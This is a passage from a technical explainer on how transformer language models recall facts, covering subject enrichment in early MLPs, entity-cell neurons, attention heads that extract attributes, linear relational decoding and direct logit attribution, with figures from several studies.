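At the last subject token, the attributes rate rises through the layers to nearly 50 percent in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, the rate is much higher at this token than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. The average of the subject tokens' starting vectors has a rate of only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. The best single starting vector in each subject averages 19.3 and 28.6 percent, respectively. The layers must therefore add most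 of the associations.

For the hockey player Mark Messier, the projection in layer 25 of GPT-2 XL includes Jr, Sr, era, senior and Clarence. By layer 35 it includes hockey, NHL, Rangers, Canucks, Oilers, Islanders and Leafs. Messier played for the Rangers, Canucks and Oilers, but never for the Islanders or the Leafs. The attributes rate can't distinguish these cases, because paragraphs about a player also mention rival teams. It measures association with the subject, so a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of the top tokens are true attributes of the subject.

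Projection also works poorly on early vectors, so some of the rise could come from the method rather than the model. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate is low at the starting vectors and still increases in the last few layers, where projection is more accurate. The timing is less certain than the rise. In Pythia, a classifier could identify an athlete's sport by layer 6, while in GPT-2 XL the projection for Messier shows no sign of hockey at layer 25. The models differ, but vocabulary projection may also detect attributes well after they become available.

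Geva and colleagues used sublayer knockout to find out which components add the attributes. They set the MLP outputs at the last subject position to zero in ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, then did the same with the attention outputs. Zeroing the early MLP outputs reduced the rate by about 88 percent on average, while zeroing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent. The difference was similar in GPT-J.

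This is good evidence that the vector depends on early MLPs, but it doesn't show that those MLPs store all the missing attributes. If the early MLPs are also needed to recognize the name, removing them would prevent later layers from adding anything specific to the subject. The small effect of blocking attention is harder to explain, because attention has to combine the parts of the name. Attention layers outside the blocked range may do some of the combining, or the last token alone may suggest many of the same words, as "Montana" could suggest football without "Joe".

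To examine what the layers add, Geva and colleagues split each MLP output into the contributions of single neurons and projected the largest ones onto the vocabulary. For Brett Hull, another hockey player, a neuron in layer 4 promotes League, Hockey, ESPN and NHL. For Mark Walters, an English soccer player, one in layer 10 promotes midfielder and striker, but also touchdowns and rushing, which are American football terms. These examples, which they selected by hand, suggest that at least some early contributions concern a broad topic, as with the neuron that promotes Apple, iPod and cloud for Beats Music.

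### Entity cells

The athlete study found little sign of neurons devoted to one person, but a later search in other models found signs of them. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for entity cells, their term for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity whatever the prompt is about. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

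They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Since some neurons are always more active than others, they converted each activation to a standardized value $z$, using its mean and standard deviation over 399 general prompts. Each neuron then received a stability score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{(\text{standard deviation of } z) + \epsilon}$$

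The mean and the standard deviation are taken over the prompts about one entity, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores high if it responds strongly and almost equally to each prompt. The highest-scoring neuron becomes the candidate cell for that entity. Yona and colleagues note that they used only two prompts per entity, which can make the choice unstable. Two values can easily have a small standard deviation by chance.

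In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top candidate neuron for 99 percent of 200 well-known entities was in layers 0 to 5. To test whether these neurons affect recall, the experimenters multiplied their activations by a negative number. For the Obama neuron, a factor of −3 reduced the model's recall score for facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. Reversing and tripling a neuron's contribution is a stronger intervention than removing it, so the test shows that these neurons can selectively disrupt recall of one entity, but not that recall would fail without them.

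Yona and colleagues used an injection test to check whether one neuron can supply the entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then set one neuron to a value based on its activation for the missing entity. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present, and counted an answer as recalled if its first token was among the model's five most probable. The model recalled 63.3 percent of the answers with the correct entity's neuron, and 1.8 percent with either another entity's neuron or the average vector alone.

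The contrast is large enough that these neurons must influence which entity the model treats as the subject. The 63.3 percent is probably too high, because the experimenters chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, with strengths as high as 200 times the normal difference from the average. The result is also more about how the model accesses facts than how it stores them. One early neuron can lead to the name of Obama's spouse without containing that name, if later layers retrieve it once the model has identified the entity.

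The same neuron usually responds to different forms of a name. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, as did "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" in several scripts. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons represent entities rather than strings of tokens, though the evidence comes from only three entities. Their list of 200 neurons also includes some counterexamples. Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. These neurons may respond mainly to the final word of the name.

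Further training of Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions left the top cell unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities. In other model families, the candidates were generally spread over more layers, and fewer of them passed the tests:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of those, cells that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
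| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

These injection figures count entities rather than questions and allow up to five neurons per entity, although in Qwen2.5-7B a single neuron was enough for all but one entity. In OLMo, suppressing an entity's neuron also affected the control entity. The newer Qwen3-8B also gave weaker results than Qwen2.5-7B. The method may miss entities that other models represent with many neurons together, as the athlete study found Pythia does. A model can therefore identify a subject with a single neuron, but this is apparently not the usual way.

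### Whether MLPs do this in every model family

Choe and colleagues got conflicting results for Qwen, but in their severing test, it depended less on early attention than GPT-2 XL did. Corrupting the MLP outputs reduced the restored vector's effect by 70 percent in GPT-2 XL and by 84 to 89 percent in small Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Corrupting the attention outputs reduced the effect by 31 percent in GPT-2 XL and by 11 percent or less in the others.

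Choe and colleagues trust the severing test less than their knockout test, because information can take other routes around a severed attention layer. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, knocking out early MLPs caused a clear drop in output tokens related to the subject. In the small Qwen model and the DeepSeek model derived from it, knocking out early attention also caused a clear drop.

However, the results don't always follow model family. Llama-3.2-3B also lost many related tokens without early attention, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B followed the GPT pattern. GPT-2 Large showed a strong early attention effect in tracing, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Each model's results come from only 100 facts.

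Choe and colleagues tested whether early attention in Qwen merely merges the parts of the subject's name by using 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which leave nothing to merge. Early attention still mattered more in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, so merging can't be the whole explanation. Attention may also transform the subject's own token, much like another layer of token embedding. In all four models, the position right after the subject also became more important in these prompts, perhaps because some of the enrichment moves there when the name is short.

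No single design choice accounts for the difference. Llama-3.2-1B has the same type of attention as Qwen and a vocabulary of similar size, but follows the GPT pattern. Neither the width of the MLPs nor the number of attention heads separates the groups. DeepSeek models built on Qwen have tracing results similar to Qwen's, and the one built on Llama has results similar to Llama's. The pattern therefore probably comes from the original model's design or pretraining and persists after fine-tuning.

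Qwen models are unlikely to rely on attention instead of MLPs, because the clearest examples of entity cells (single MLP neurons that control access to an entity) come from that family. Early attention may prepare the subject's vector so that these neurons can respond to it, in which case removing either would disrupt recall. Researchers could test this by canceling early attention in Qwen2.5-7B and checking whether the entity cells still activate.

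## How attention heads in later layers extract the attribute

In the three-stage account, once the vector at "Music" is enriched and the relation has reached "by", attention heads in later layers bring "Apple" to the last position.

### Extraction events

Attention knockout showed that something important moves from the subject to the last position in the middle-to-upper layers, but not what it is. It could be the attribute itself, or a general description of the subject that later layers interpret. To find out, Geva and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to what each attention layer adds at the last position. If the top token matches the model's final prediction, they count an extraction event:

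$$\arg\max\left(E\,a_N^{\ell}\right) = \arg\max\left(p_N\right)$$

Here $a_N^{\ell}$ is the attention output at the last position $N$ in layer $\ell$, $E$ is the output matrix, and $p_N$ contains the model's final probabilities. In the running example, a layer has an extraction event if its attention output alone ranks "Apple" above every other token. The same test works for MLP outputs.

In GPT-2 XL, attention produced at least one extraction event for 68.2 percent of the queries, and MLPs did so for 31.3 percent. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7 and 41 percent. These events occur in the same layers where blocking attention to the subject harms predictions most, so the information that moves there often includes the attribute itself.

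In GPT-2 XL, 17.4 percent of cases had an MLP extraction event after an attention layer had already extracted the answer, and another 10.2 percent had an MLP event but no extraction by attention. If these are shares of all queries, as their sum suggests, then about a fifth of the queries had no extraction event of either kind, even though the model answered them correctly. The test for an extraction event is strict, because several layers can each raise the score of "Apple" without any of them ranking it first.

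Geva and colleagues then repeated the test while restricting what the last position could attend to:

| Positions available to the last position | Queries with an attention event, GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| All except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Itself only | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| The last subject token only | 23.5% | 31.3% |
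| The first position only | 0% | 0% |

In GPT-2 XL, much more extraction occurs when the last position can attend to both the last subject token and itself than when it can attend to only one of them. This fits the idea that the relation, already at the last position, determines what attention takes from the subject. GPT-J supports this less clearly, since letting the last position attend to itself as well as the last subject token adds only 3.5 points. Most of these restrictions also cut off the first position in many prompts, which lowers performance for unrelated reasons.

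Extraction also continues for nearly a third of the queries when the subject is blocked. Some subject information may have arrived through unblocked layers, and some prompts suggest the answer by their wording alone.

To test whether attention just copies the token that already ranks first at "Music", Geva and colleagues looked up the attribute's rank in the projection of the subject vector at each extraction event in GPT-2 XL. The average rank was 999.5, compared with 1 in the attention output. The heads therefore raise one attribute above hundreds of candidates. But a few very poor ranks can distort an average, and vocabulary projection may miss an attribute that the vector stores in a different format.

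In a final test of how extraction depends on enrichment, Geva and colleagues replaced the enriched subject vectors fed to the attention layers above with the subject's vectors from an early layer (0, 1, 5, 10 or 20). This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50 percent. Using early vectors for the other tokens had a weaker effect, so those vectors seem to be ready sooner. For all positions, most of the recovery came from the first layer. For the other tokens, the extraction rate rose from 0.05 with vectors from layer 0 to 0.59 with vectors from layer 1.

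### Subject-attribute pairs in the heads' weights

Extraction doesn't depend entirely on what the early MLPs have added, because a head's value-output matrix $W_{OV}$ can itself link related tokens, such as "iPod" and "Apple". To read this matrix as a table of word pairs, Geva and colleagues multiplied it on both sides by the model's token vectors:

$$G = E\,W_{OV}\,E^{\top}$$

$E$ has one row per token, so $G$ has a row and a column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens. The row for "iPod" gives the score each token would receive if the head attended to a plain "iPod" vector and copied it.

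A head matched an extraction event if its table had the attribute among the ten highest entries in the row of any of the subject's tokens. Matching heads existed for 30.2 percent of the events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. (The first figure equals the extraction rate with a blocked subject only by coincidence.) The matches in GPT-2 XL involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the attribute for at least 10 percent of the queries, and their tables contain hundreds of pairs, such as Blackhawks and Chicago, or Minneapolis and Minnesota.

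These pairs suggest that attention weights, like the MLPs, store some factual associations. They could also help explain why extraction often still works when the subject vectors are not enriched, since a head that maps "iPod" to "Apple" can work with little enrichment.

The table only approximates what a head does, because in a real prompt the head receives a vector that dozens of layers have changed, not a plain token vector. It also doesn't explain most extraction events, about 70 percent in GPT-2 XL and 60 percent in GPT-J. The table pairs tokens without recording the relation between them, such as whether Chicago is the Blackhawks' home or their founder. It also doesn't record whether the head attends to the subject, the relation or both.

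Some of the pairs are also not facts about the subject. For the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch, a head in layer 44 maps "van" to Dutch, Netherlands, Amsterdam and Holland. This includes the right city here, but the head would produce the same words for almost anyone with "van" in their name. Another head maps the token "ito", from the baseball player Barry Zito, to baseball terms such as "pitcher", but also to the video game terms "RPGs" and "Bethesda".

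### Relations as linear functions

The head tables cover single components. A different approach summarizes everything the model does between the enriched subject vector and the prediction, without asking which component does it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that for many relations this whole computation is close to a linear function with a constant added:

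$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the vector at the last subject position in an intermediate layer, and $o$ is the final vector at the last position, from which the model predicts the attribute. $W$ and $b$ depend on the relation but not on the subject. If the formula holds for "is owned by", the same $W$ and $b$ turn the vector for Beats Music into one from which the model predicts "Apple", and the vector for YouTube into one from which it predicts "Google".

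Hernandez and colleagues don't train $W$ and $b$. They calculate them from the model itself. Let $F$ be the function that the model computes from $s$ to $o$ when the rest of the prompt is fixed. Its Jacobian $J(s)$ is a matrix that records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. They calculate it for eight example subjects $s_i$ and average:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} J(s_i) \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[F(s_i) - J(s_i)\,s_i\right]$$

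The factor $\beta$ corrects for $W$'s systematic underestimate of how much the model's output changes between subjects. In four relations that were checked, the output changed about 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as $W$ predicted. A single value of $\beta$ is chosen for each model, and for GPT-J it is 2.25.

#### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a subject vector has only two numbers, $s = (x, y)$. The first is positive for Apple products and negative for Google products, and the second is positive for hardware and negative for software. For the relation "is owned by", the model computes

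$$F(x, y) = (1,\; x + 0.1\,xy)$$

The first output number is always 1 and favors company names, and the second indicates which company. The product $xy$ makes the function slightly nonlinear.

Take two examples, the iPod at $(1, 1)$ and Gmail at $(-1, -1)$. The Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{iPod}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{Gmail}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

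and averaging as above gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a new subject, Beats Music at $(0.8, -1)$, with $\beta = 1$, the formula gives $(1, 0.7)$ and the model gives $(1, 0.72)$. If the output vectors for the tokens are $(1, 1)$ for "Apple", $(1, -1)$ for "Google" and $(-1, 0)$ for "software", the formula's scores are 1.7, 0.3 and −1. The formula and the model both rank "Apple" first. The constant $b$ rules out tokens of the wrong kind, and $Ws$ selects among the companies. A question about the type of product would need a different $W$ that depends on $y$ but not $x$, so one subject vector can serve several relations.

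Suppose a relation's answer depends on whether $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, and the model computes $F(x, y) = xy$, which gives the correct answer for subjects at all four corners, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. The Jacobian, $(y, x)$, averages to zero over those corners, and $b$ is also zero, so the formula gives the same output for every subject. The subject vector contains both facts, but no linear function can combine them into the answer.

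#### Which relations fit the formula

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, using only those the model recalled correctly. They measured faithfulness, which is how often the formula and the full model have the same top token for new subjects. In GPT-J, it exceeded 60 percent for almost half the relations. They also tested whether the formula can guide an edit, such as making the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. They took the difference between the two output vectors, used an approximate inverse of $W$ to convert it into a change to the subject vector, and ran the model with the changed vector.

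| Relation (GPT-J) | Distinct answers in the dataset | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Person's native language | 30 | 65% | 87% |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Product's company | 30 | 31% | 54% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

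The edits are the better evidence that the formula captures something the model uses, because they change the model's own answer. For almost all relations, the edits succeeded more often than the formula's predictions did. A direction can evidently be accurate enough to move the model from one answer to another but not to reproduce every answer.

GPT-J named the right CEO for 69 companies, so poor recall doesn't explain the failures. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a single layer can't encode very large sets of names linearly, and that the model uses a more complicated procedure over several layers. But the size of the answer set can't be the whole explanation, because the formula also fails for most products, which have only 30 possible companies in the dataset. The product-to-company relation is also the closest to "Beats Music is owned by", so the running example may not be a good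 case for linear decoding.

Decoding the subject vector directly, or only adding a constant to it, reproduced far fewer answers than the full formula, so both $W$ and $b$ matter in general. For word forms, however, $W$ alone works nearly as well as the full formula in GPT-J and Llama-7B, according to *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025). Applying the full formula to the subject's starting vector also gave low faithfulness, which again points to enrichment.

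The formula also works only in some layers. For an athlete's sport, it worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When the answer came directly after the name, without relation words in between, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that later layers at the subject position switch from describing the subject to predicting the next word, which is part of the relation when relation words follow the name.

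The same formula can extract an attribute from the subject vector even when the model's answer follows something else in the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues wrote "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. The model ranked the true answer first on only 2 percent of 11,891 such prompts. Applying the relation's $W$ and $b$ to the vector at the last mention of the subject gave the true answer on 54 percent.

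All these scores count only the first token of the answer. Many universities' names begin with "University", so the formula can match the model's first token without identifying the right university. Fathers' names also often share a first token, with only 41 percent of those in the dataset having a unique one, yet the formula scored just 7 percent for fathers.

#### What the formula picks up

Later work suggests that the fit depends largely on the subject vector. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5 percent faithfulness for capitals and 7.5 percent for fathers. They then tried to predict how well the linear formula would work for each relation without using the relation itself. For each type of subject, they averaged Jacobians under the neutral prompt "…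 is known for" and used the result to turn a subject's vector into a ranking of tokens. The formula tended to work better for relations where the model's answer ranked higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.74 across 28 relations.

This suggests that a relation is easy to decode when the attribute is already prominent in the subject vector before the model processes a question. A country's capital is prominent, while a person's father usually isn't. Prominence doesn't fully explain faithfulness either. Faithfulness was 38 points lower for fathers and 26 points lower for CEOs than predicted from the neutral prompt, while relations with few possible answers did better than predicted. For example, names are not "known for" a gender, but there are only two possible outputs for the formula.

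A linear decoder can also fit a relation well without the model having a separate function for that relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, trained linear decoders and applied each one to the subjects of every other relation. Some decoders scored above 70 percent on relations they weren't trained for. The decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait partly worked on one another's subjects, as did the decoders for the country of a capital and the country of a dish. The decoders seem to extract broad properties, such as "the country of this thing", rather than precise relations.

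Because of this overlap, Christ and colleagues could compress 47 matrices with about 788 million numbers into fewer than a million and still outperform decoders calculated with Hernandez and colleagues' method. The compressed decoders did less well on new subjects, averaging 42 percent across a larger set of 79 relations, against 30 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

The model and the wording can also matter. Hernandez and colleagues got nearly the same scores with several phrasings of a relation. But in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a trained probe on properties of sentences, such as tense and truthfulness, and found that the effect of rephrasing differed between relations. Their linear approximation for tense was also much closer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

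### A stack of answers in the subject vector

Linear decoding suggests a simple design in which the subject vector already contains the answer to every question about the subject, and the relation only selects one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that this design can work with surprisingly short vectors.

The setting has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation assigns every subject a different attribute from a shared set of $N$. The assignments are random, so the model can't infer one fact from another. Each attribute $k$ has a code $v_k$, a list of $6\log_2 N$ numbers, each either 1 or −1. At this length, the codes can be chosen so that no two are too similar for the output layer to tell apart.

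The vector for subject $i$ is a stack of the codes for its $R$ answers, followed by a zero. The vector for relation $j$ has zeros where the stack would be and the number $j$ at the end:

$$x_i = \begin{pmatrix} v_{g_1(i)} \\ \vdots \\ v_{g_R(i)} \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad r_j = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \vdots \\ 0 \\ j \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $g_j(i)$ is the attribute of subject $i$ under relation $j$. The model then answers in two steps.

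1. Attention adds the two vectors at the last position. The result contains the whole stack and the number $j$.
2. An MLP computes $f_\ell = 2\,|j - \ell|$ for each block $\ell$ of the stack. This is 0 for the requested block and at least 2 for all others. It then replaces each number $v$ in the block with

$$\max(0,\, v - f_\ell) - \max(0,\, -v - f_\ell)$$

For the requested block, $f_\ell$ is 0 and the expression equals $v$. For any other block, both terms are zero, because $v$ is 1 or −1 and the MLP subtracts at least 2. Adding up the blocks leaves the code of the requested attribute.

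Suppose relation 1 is the owner and relation 2 is the founding year. Beats Music has the shortened codes $(1, -1)$ for the owner and $(-1, -1)$ for the founding year. For a question about the owner, $j = 1$, so $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = 2$. The first block stays $(1, -1)$ and the second becomes $(0, 0)$. For a question about the founding year, the same MLP keeps the second block instead.

In this version, attention copies everything and the MLP selects, which differs from how Geva and colleagues describe extraction. The proof also covers a version closer to their account, with no MLP and one attention head for each relation. Head $j$ attends to the subject only if the prompt contains relation $j$, and it copies only block $j$.

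The theorem proves that vectors of length $6R\log_2 N + 1$ are enough, so doubling the number of subjects adds only $6R$ numbers to each vector. The MLP's width also grows only with $R\log N$, because it stores no facts. The model instead keeps them in the table of subject vectors, which has a row for every subject, and the total number of parameters is similar to when the MLP stores the facts. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this solution.

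To test that, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. With 16 relations, the models memorized all 65,536 facts once the vectors had at least 128 numbers, far fewer than the 1,153 in the construction. When the subject vectors were fixed at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the models needed at least 512 numbers per vector. The trained vectors also had the predicted structure. For each relation, a linear function could recover the attribute from the subject vector almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit it.

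Ravfogel and colleagues tested the MLP's role most directly by replacing all the facts. They drew new random facts and calculated subject vectors that encoded them in the format the model had learned. Without any retraining, the MLP reached substantial accuracy on the new facts. An MLP that had memorized particular facts would have failed, so this one had learned a general way to select from the stack.

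The errors fit the same design. When the vectors had only 48 numbers, too few to hold everything, accuracy fell to 59 percent, and 84 percent of the errors were attributes of the right subject for a different relation. If the errors were random, that share would be 0.37 percent. When the subject vectors were random and fixed, with similar accuracy, it was 39 percent.

The evidence from pretrained language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the attribute's output vector from the vector at the subject. In two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-14B, the probes ranked the right token first for 53 to 55 percent of the Wikipedia and Wikidata facts that the models could recall. Always choosing the most common answer would be right for 14 to 18 percent. The probes worked best about three-quarters of the way through the network, so any stack of answers probably comes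 from enrichment rather than the starting vectors. But the probes show only that the attributes can be read from the subject's vector, and the causal tests all used small, single-layer models and random facts.

### Which stages depend on language

If the subject vector contains answers and the last position determines which one to extract, then swapping the vector at the last position between prompts should change the question without changing the subject. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* while investigating where language enters the process. They used XGLM and EuroLLM, which are the same general type of model as GPT, and mT5, which processes the input and generates the output with separate stacks of layers. The facts were in English and ten other languages, but each model's results exclude some languages because it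 answered too few questions in them.

The researchers first used pairs of prompts in the same language. They saved the vector at the last position of "The capital of France is" and inserted it at the same layer into "The language spoken in Germany is". At certain layers, the model answered "Berlin", because the inserted vector supplied the relation and the model applied it to the subject of the second prompt. With vectors from later layers, the answer became "Paris", because the inserted vector already contained the attribute. In English, this change came at the layers where extraction events peaked.

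This is some of the clearest evidence for the order of the last two stages because, unlike knockout, it separates the relation from the attribute. It also supports using vocabulary projection to find the layer where extraction happens, since two quite different methods give the same layer.

The next experiments moved vectors from English prompts into other languages:

- **Same relation, different subject.** The vector from "France's capital is" went into "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is). Just before extraction, the models often answered with the English "Berlin" rather than the Spanish "Berlín". The vector had brought the output language with it, but not yet the attribute.
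- **Different relation, same subject.** The vector from "France's capital is" went into "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is). In the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, the models often answered "París". The vector contained the relation, while the language still came from the Spanish prompt.

In these two models, the last position therefore receives the relation first, then the output language, and then the attribute. In mT5, the relation and language arrive at about the same time. A relation from an English prompt works with a subject from a Spanish one, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that subject enrichment and the relation are largely independent of language, while extraction is language-specific. For this to work, the vectors only have to be similar enough across languages for the later layers to use them. All the inserted vectors came from English,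 so the experiments don't cover transfer between other languages, such as Turkish and Russian.

The components that extract the attribute also vary by model and language. In XGLM and EuroLLM, later-layer MLPs had many extraction events in most languages, often with no earlier extraction event in attention. These MLPs may convert a concept brought over by attention into a word in the right language, but the experiments don't test this. In English, attention did most of the extraction in both models, as in GPT-2 XL. In mT5, the attention layers connecting the encoder and decoder did most of the extraction.

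The knockout results were also less orderly than in GPT-2 XL. Blocking the subject still did the most damage in later layers, but blocking the other tokens did damage throughout the network, with an early and a late peak in EuroLLM and mT5. The late peak may occur partly because these tokens also help indicate the output language, and that information arrives in the late layers.

### Why the reading runs only one way

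A model trained on "Beats Music is owned by Apple" can complete that sentence but may fail when asked which streaming service Apple owns. Training on "A is B" doesn't by itself teach a model "B is A", a failure researchers call the reversal curse. The extraction stage partly explains it.

In the stack construction, the owner block of the Beats Music vector contains the code for Apple. When the question starts from Apple, the model loads Apple's stack, which doesn't contain Beats Music unless training has put it there. To use the original fact, the model would have to search the stacks of all possible subjects for one with Apple's code in the owner block. Attention can't do this because it only reads from positions in the prompt, and Beats Music isn't there.

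The weights of attention heads have the same one-way structure. The score for "Apple" in the row for "iPod" can be high even if the score for "iPod" in the row for "Apple" is low. One head that Geva and colleagues examined does have pairs in both directions, such as Chicago with Illinois and Illinois with Chicago. These are separate entries, and the model probably has both because both orders are common in text.

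The model has no step that inverts the linear decoder's $W$ to get from an attribute back to a subject. Hernandez and colleagues invert $W$ for their edits, but only to adjust a subject vector they already have. Even if the model did invert $W$, the result wouldn't identify a single subject, because many subjects can share an attribute.

Training on the sentence does little to create the missing entry. The model learns to predict "Apple" from the tokens before it, which strengthens the path from "Music" to "Apple". Because "Beats Music" comes before "Apple" in the sentence, the model isn't trained to predict "Beats Music" from "Apple". This explains why the reverse fact needs its own place in the weights, but not why models fail to learn a general habit of storing facts both ways. The explanation is also inferred from how extraction works, not from an experiment on reversed questions.

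## Whether the answer is selected or added up from several sources

The enriched vector at "Music" contains many associations, so the later layers still have to produce "Apple" rather than "streaming". According to Geva and colleagues, the model selects the answer. The vector at the last position, which by then contains the relation, acts as a query that extracts the matching attribute from the subject vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue that the model mostly adds up separate contributions. Some components use only the subject and raise the scores of things associated with it, while others use only the question and raise the scores of its possible answers. In this account, "Apple" gets the highest total because both kinds of component raise its score.

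The two accounts predict different results when the question changes from the owner of Beats Music to its founding year. If the answer is selected, what the heads bring from "Music" should change, whereas if it is added up, they should bring much the same information and the change should come from other components.

### Direct logit attribution

Testing this requires a measure of how much each component contributes to each possible answer. A token's score before the softmax is its logit. Multiplying a sum, such as the final vector, by the output matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding up. The logit of "Apple" is therefore also a sum, with one term for each component. Direct logit attribution calculates these terms. For an attention head $h$ and a token $w$,

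$$\mathrm{DLA}_h(w) = \mathrm{head}_N \cdot e_w = \sum_{j \le N} A_{Nj}\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot e_w$$

where $N$ is the last position and $e_w$ is the row of the output matrix that belongs to $w$. The first expression is vocabulary projection for a single head. The second splits the result by source token, a step that Ferrando and colleagues also describe. It shows how much of a head's support for "Apple" comes from attending to "Music" and how much from attending to "owned".

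The model rescales the final vector before multiplying it by the output matrix, and the method treats this rescaling as a fixed factor. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a contribution to one logit has no meaning by itself. Chughtai and colleagues therefore measure each contribution relative to the average over the vocabulary.

### Four contributors in Pythia 2.8B

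Chughtai and colleagues applied the method to Pythia 2.8B, using 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", for ten relations. For each prompt they also listed two kinds of wrong answers: other attributes of the subject, such as Rome and ruins, and answers that fit the relation but not the subject, such as Egypt and Greece. The lists let them check whether a component promotes "Italy" in particular or a whole group of related words.

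For each relation, they classified each head by where its support for the correct answer comes from on average. If the subject tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation tokens, it is a subject head. If the relation tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the subject tokens, it is a relation head. All other heads are mixed heads.

Subject heads raise the logits of the subject's attributes, largely regardless of the relation in the prompt. Head 17 in layer 22 extracts "basketball" from the vector at the end of "Michael Jordan". When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the logit of "basketball" significantly. Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. Each head covers a narrow range of attributes, which doesn't always match the relation. A head in layer 17 extracts the USA and Chicago for Michael Jordan, London and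 the UK for David Beckham, and Italy and Rome for the Colosseum. A head that usually extracts sports gives "fight" for the Colosseum.

Relation heads attend to words such as "country" and raise the scores of many possible answers. For the Eiffel Tower, the most important relation head raises the scores of England, the Netherlands, France and Germany, along with general words such as "territory". Its preferences among countries stay nearly the same for other landmarks. Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes. On average this didn't reduce performance, so these heads don't seem to carry information about the particular athlete.

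Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation tokens. For a prompt about which country the Colosseum is in, one head in layer 23 adds about 1.26 to the logit of "Italy", of which 0.96 comes from the subject tokens and 0.30 from the relation tokens.

The fourth contributor is the MLPs at the last position. Their combined output also raises many possible answers without favoring the correct one. For the Eiffel Tower, the tokens they raise most include the beginnings of Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia.

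Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18 percent of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLPs 30 percent. These shares leave out several components that suppress the answer. The final ranking of tokens also shows traces of both the subject and the relation. For the Colosseum's country, "Italy" comes first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Rome" is weak evidence of a separate contribution from the subject, because the model may represent Rome and Italy so similarly that raising one also raises the other. It is harder to explain the title "CBE" that way, which ranks 31st when the prompt asks for Stephen Hawking's university.

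### A worked sum

Suppose the model has only three candidate answers for "The Colosseum is in the country of", and the subject and the relation contribute the following invented logits. Each percentage is the probability softmax would give from its column alone.

| Token | Subject part | Relation part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 (48.8%) | 2 (46.8%) | 5 (84.4%) |
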